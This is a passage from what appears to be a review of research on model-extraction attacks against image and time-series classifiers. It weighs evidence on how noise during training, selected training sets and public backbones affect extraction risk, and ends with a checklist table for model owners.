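Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, tested whether adding noise during training hinders extraction. They trained small LeNet victims with different amounts of noise on FordA, a two-class time-series dataset. The attacker queried the victim with 15% or 30% of the test inputs, plus an equal number of slightly altered copies, and received hard labels.

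In one study, researchers concluded from the gap between the victim's accuracy and the surrogate's that moderate noise makes extraction harder. Their figures don't support this well, because with the smaller query set the gap shrank as noise increased. At the least noise, the victim was about 72% accurate and the surrogate about 57%, a gap of 15 points. The gap fell to about 10 points at moderate noise and 5 at the highest noise, where the victim's own accuracy had dropped to about 60%.

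The gap in accuracy is also a poor guide to fidelity here. With accuracies of 72% and 57%, the two models could agree on anywhere from 29% to 85% of inputs. Random guessing is right about half the time on a two-class task, so the attack barely worked even at low noise. *ML-Doctor* did measure fidelity, but its results were mixed, so an owner can't reliably tell from either study whether this training choice raises or lowers extraction risk.

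### Smaller, selected training sets

Owners can also save time by training on fewer, more useful examples. Liu and colleagues estimated how much each image contributes to accuracy, then trained one victim on a small set of high-value images and another on a larger set of low-value images. They chose the set sizes so that both victims were equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, for example, both reached about 48%. Surrogates trained from scratch matched the high-value victims more closely.

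They suggest that high-value images are typical, easy examples, so the victim learns a simpler set of features. To measure this, they use the participation ratio. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the victim's features along direction $i$, the ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 10 if the features vary equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one direction. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the ratio was 28.5 for the low-value victim and 10.8 for the high-value one. On TinyImageNet, the corresponding ratios were 265.3 and 75.0.

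The ratio also fits the results for public backbones when the surrogate started from scratch. In all four pairs, the pre-trained victim had the higher ratio and the lower fidelity. An owner can calculate the ratio from one pass over some test images, without gradients or starting weights, so it would be a low-compute alternative to MRC. But when the attacker has the same backbone, the ratio wrongly suggests that the pre-trained victim is at lower risk. Liu and colleagues also use it to explain their results, not to predict fidelity for new victims.

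### Which findings belong on a checklist

A checklist should include only findings that hold for several kinds of attacker or follow from a calculation. The use of a public backbone qualifies, provided the owner considers what the attacker's model would have in common with their own. The other findings are better treated as reasons to run a test.

| Training choice | What the owner can conclude | Where the evidence applies |
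|---|---|---|
| Public backbone with only the last layer trained | With exact probabilities, a perfect copy takes about one query per feature | Any attacker who has the backbone |
| Public backbone with further training | Test with a surrogate that starts from the same backbone | Several tasks, with hard labels or raw outputs |
| Adversarial training | Do not count it as protection | Two attacks, with opposite results |
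| Larger weights | Possible protection | Mainly attacks with artificial images |
| Ordinary quantization | No prediction | Mixed results across datasets |
| Quantization designed to resist extraction | Possible protection, at some cost in accuracy | Attacks with soft labels, mainly those with artificial images |
| Differentially private training | No prediction | Mixed results across datasets |
| Small set of high-value training images | Possible increase in risk | Surrogates trained from scratch |

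An owner whose classifier uses a public backbone can act on the first two rows at once. If only the last layer is new, returning hard labels removes the exact equations, and training more of the network makes the attacker's copy of the features less exact. But training more of the network may also raise the victim's accuracy, and on CIFAR-10 fully fine-tuned ResNets were much easier to copy than linear-probed ones. A pilot attack on both versions, using a surrogate with the same backbone, would show which effect is larger for the owner's task.
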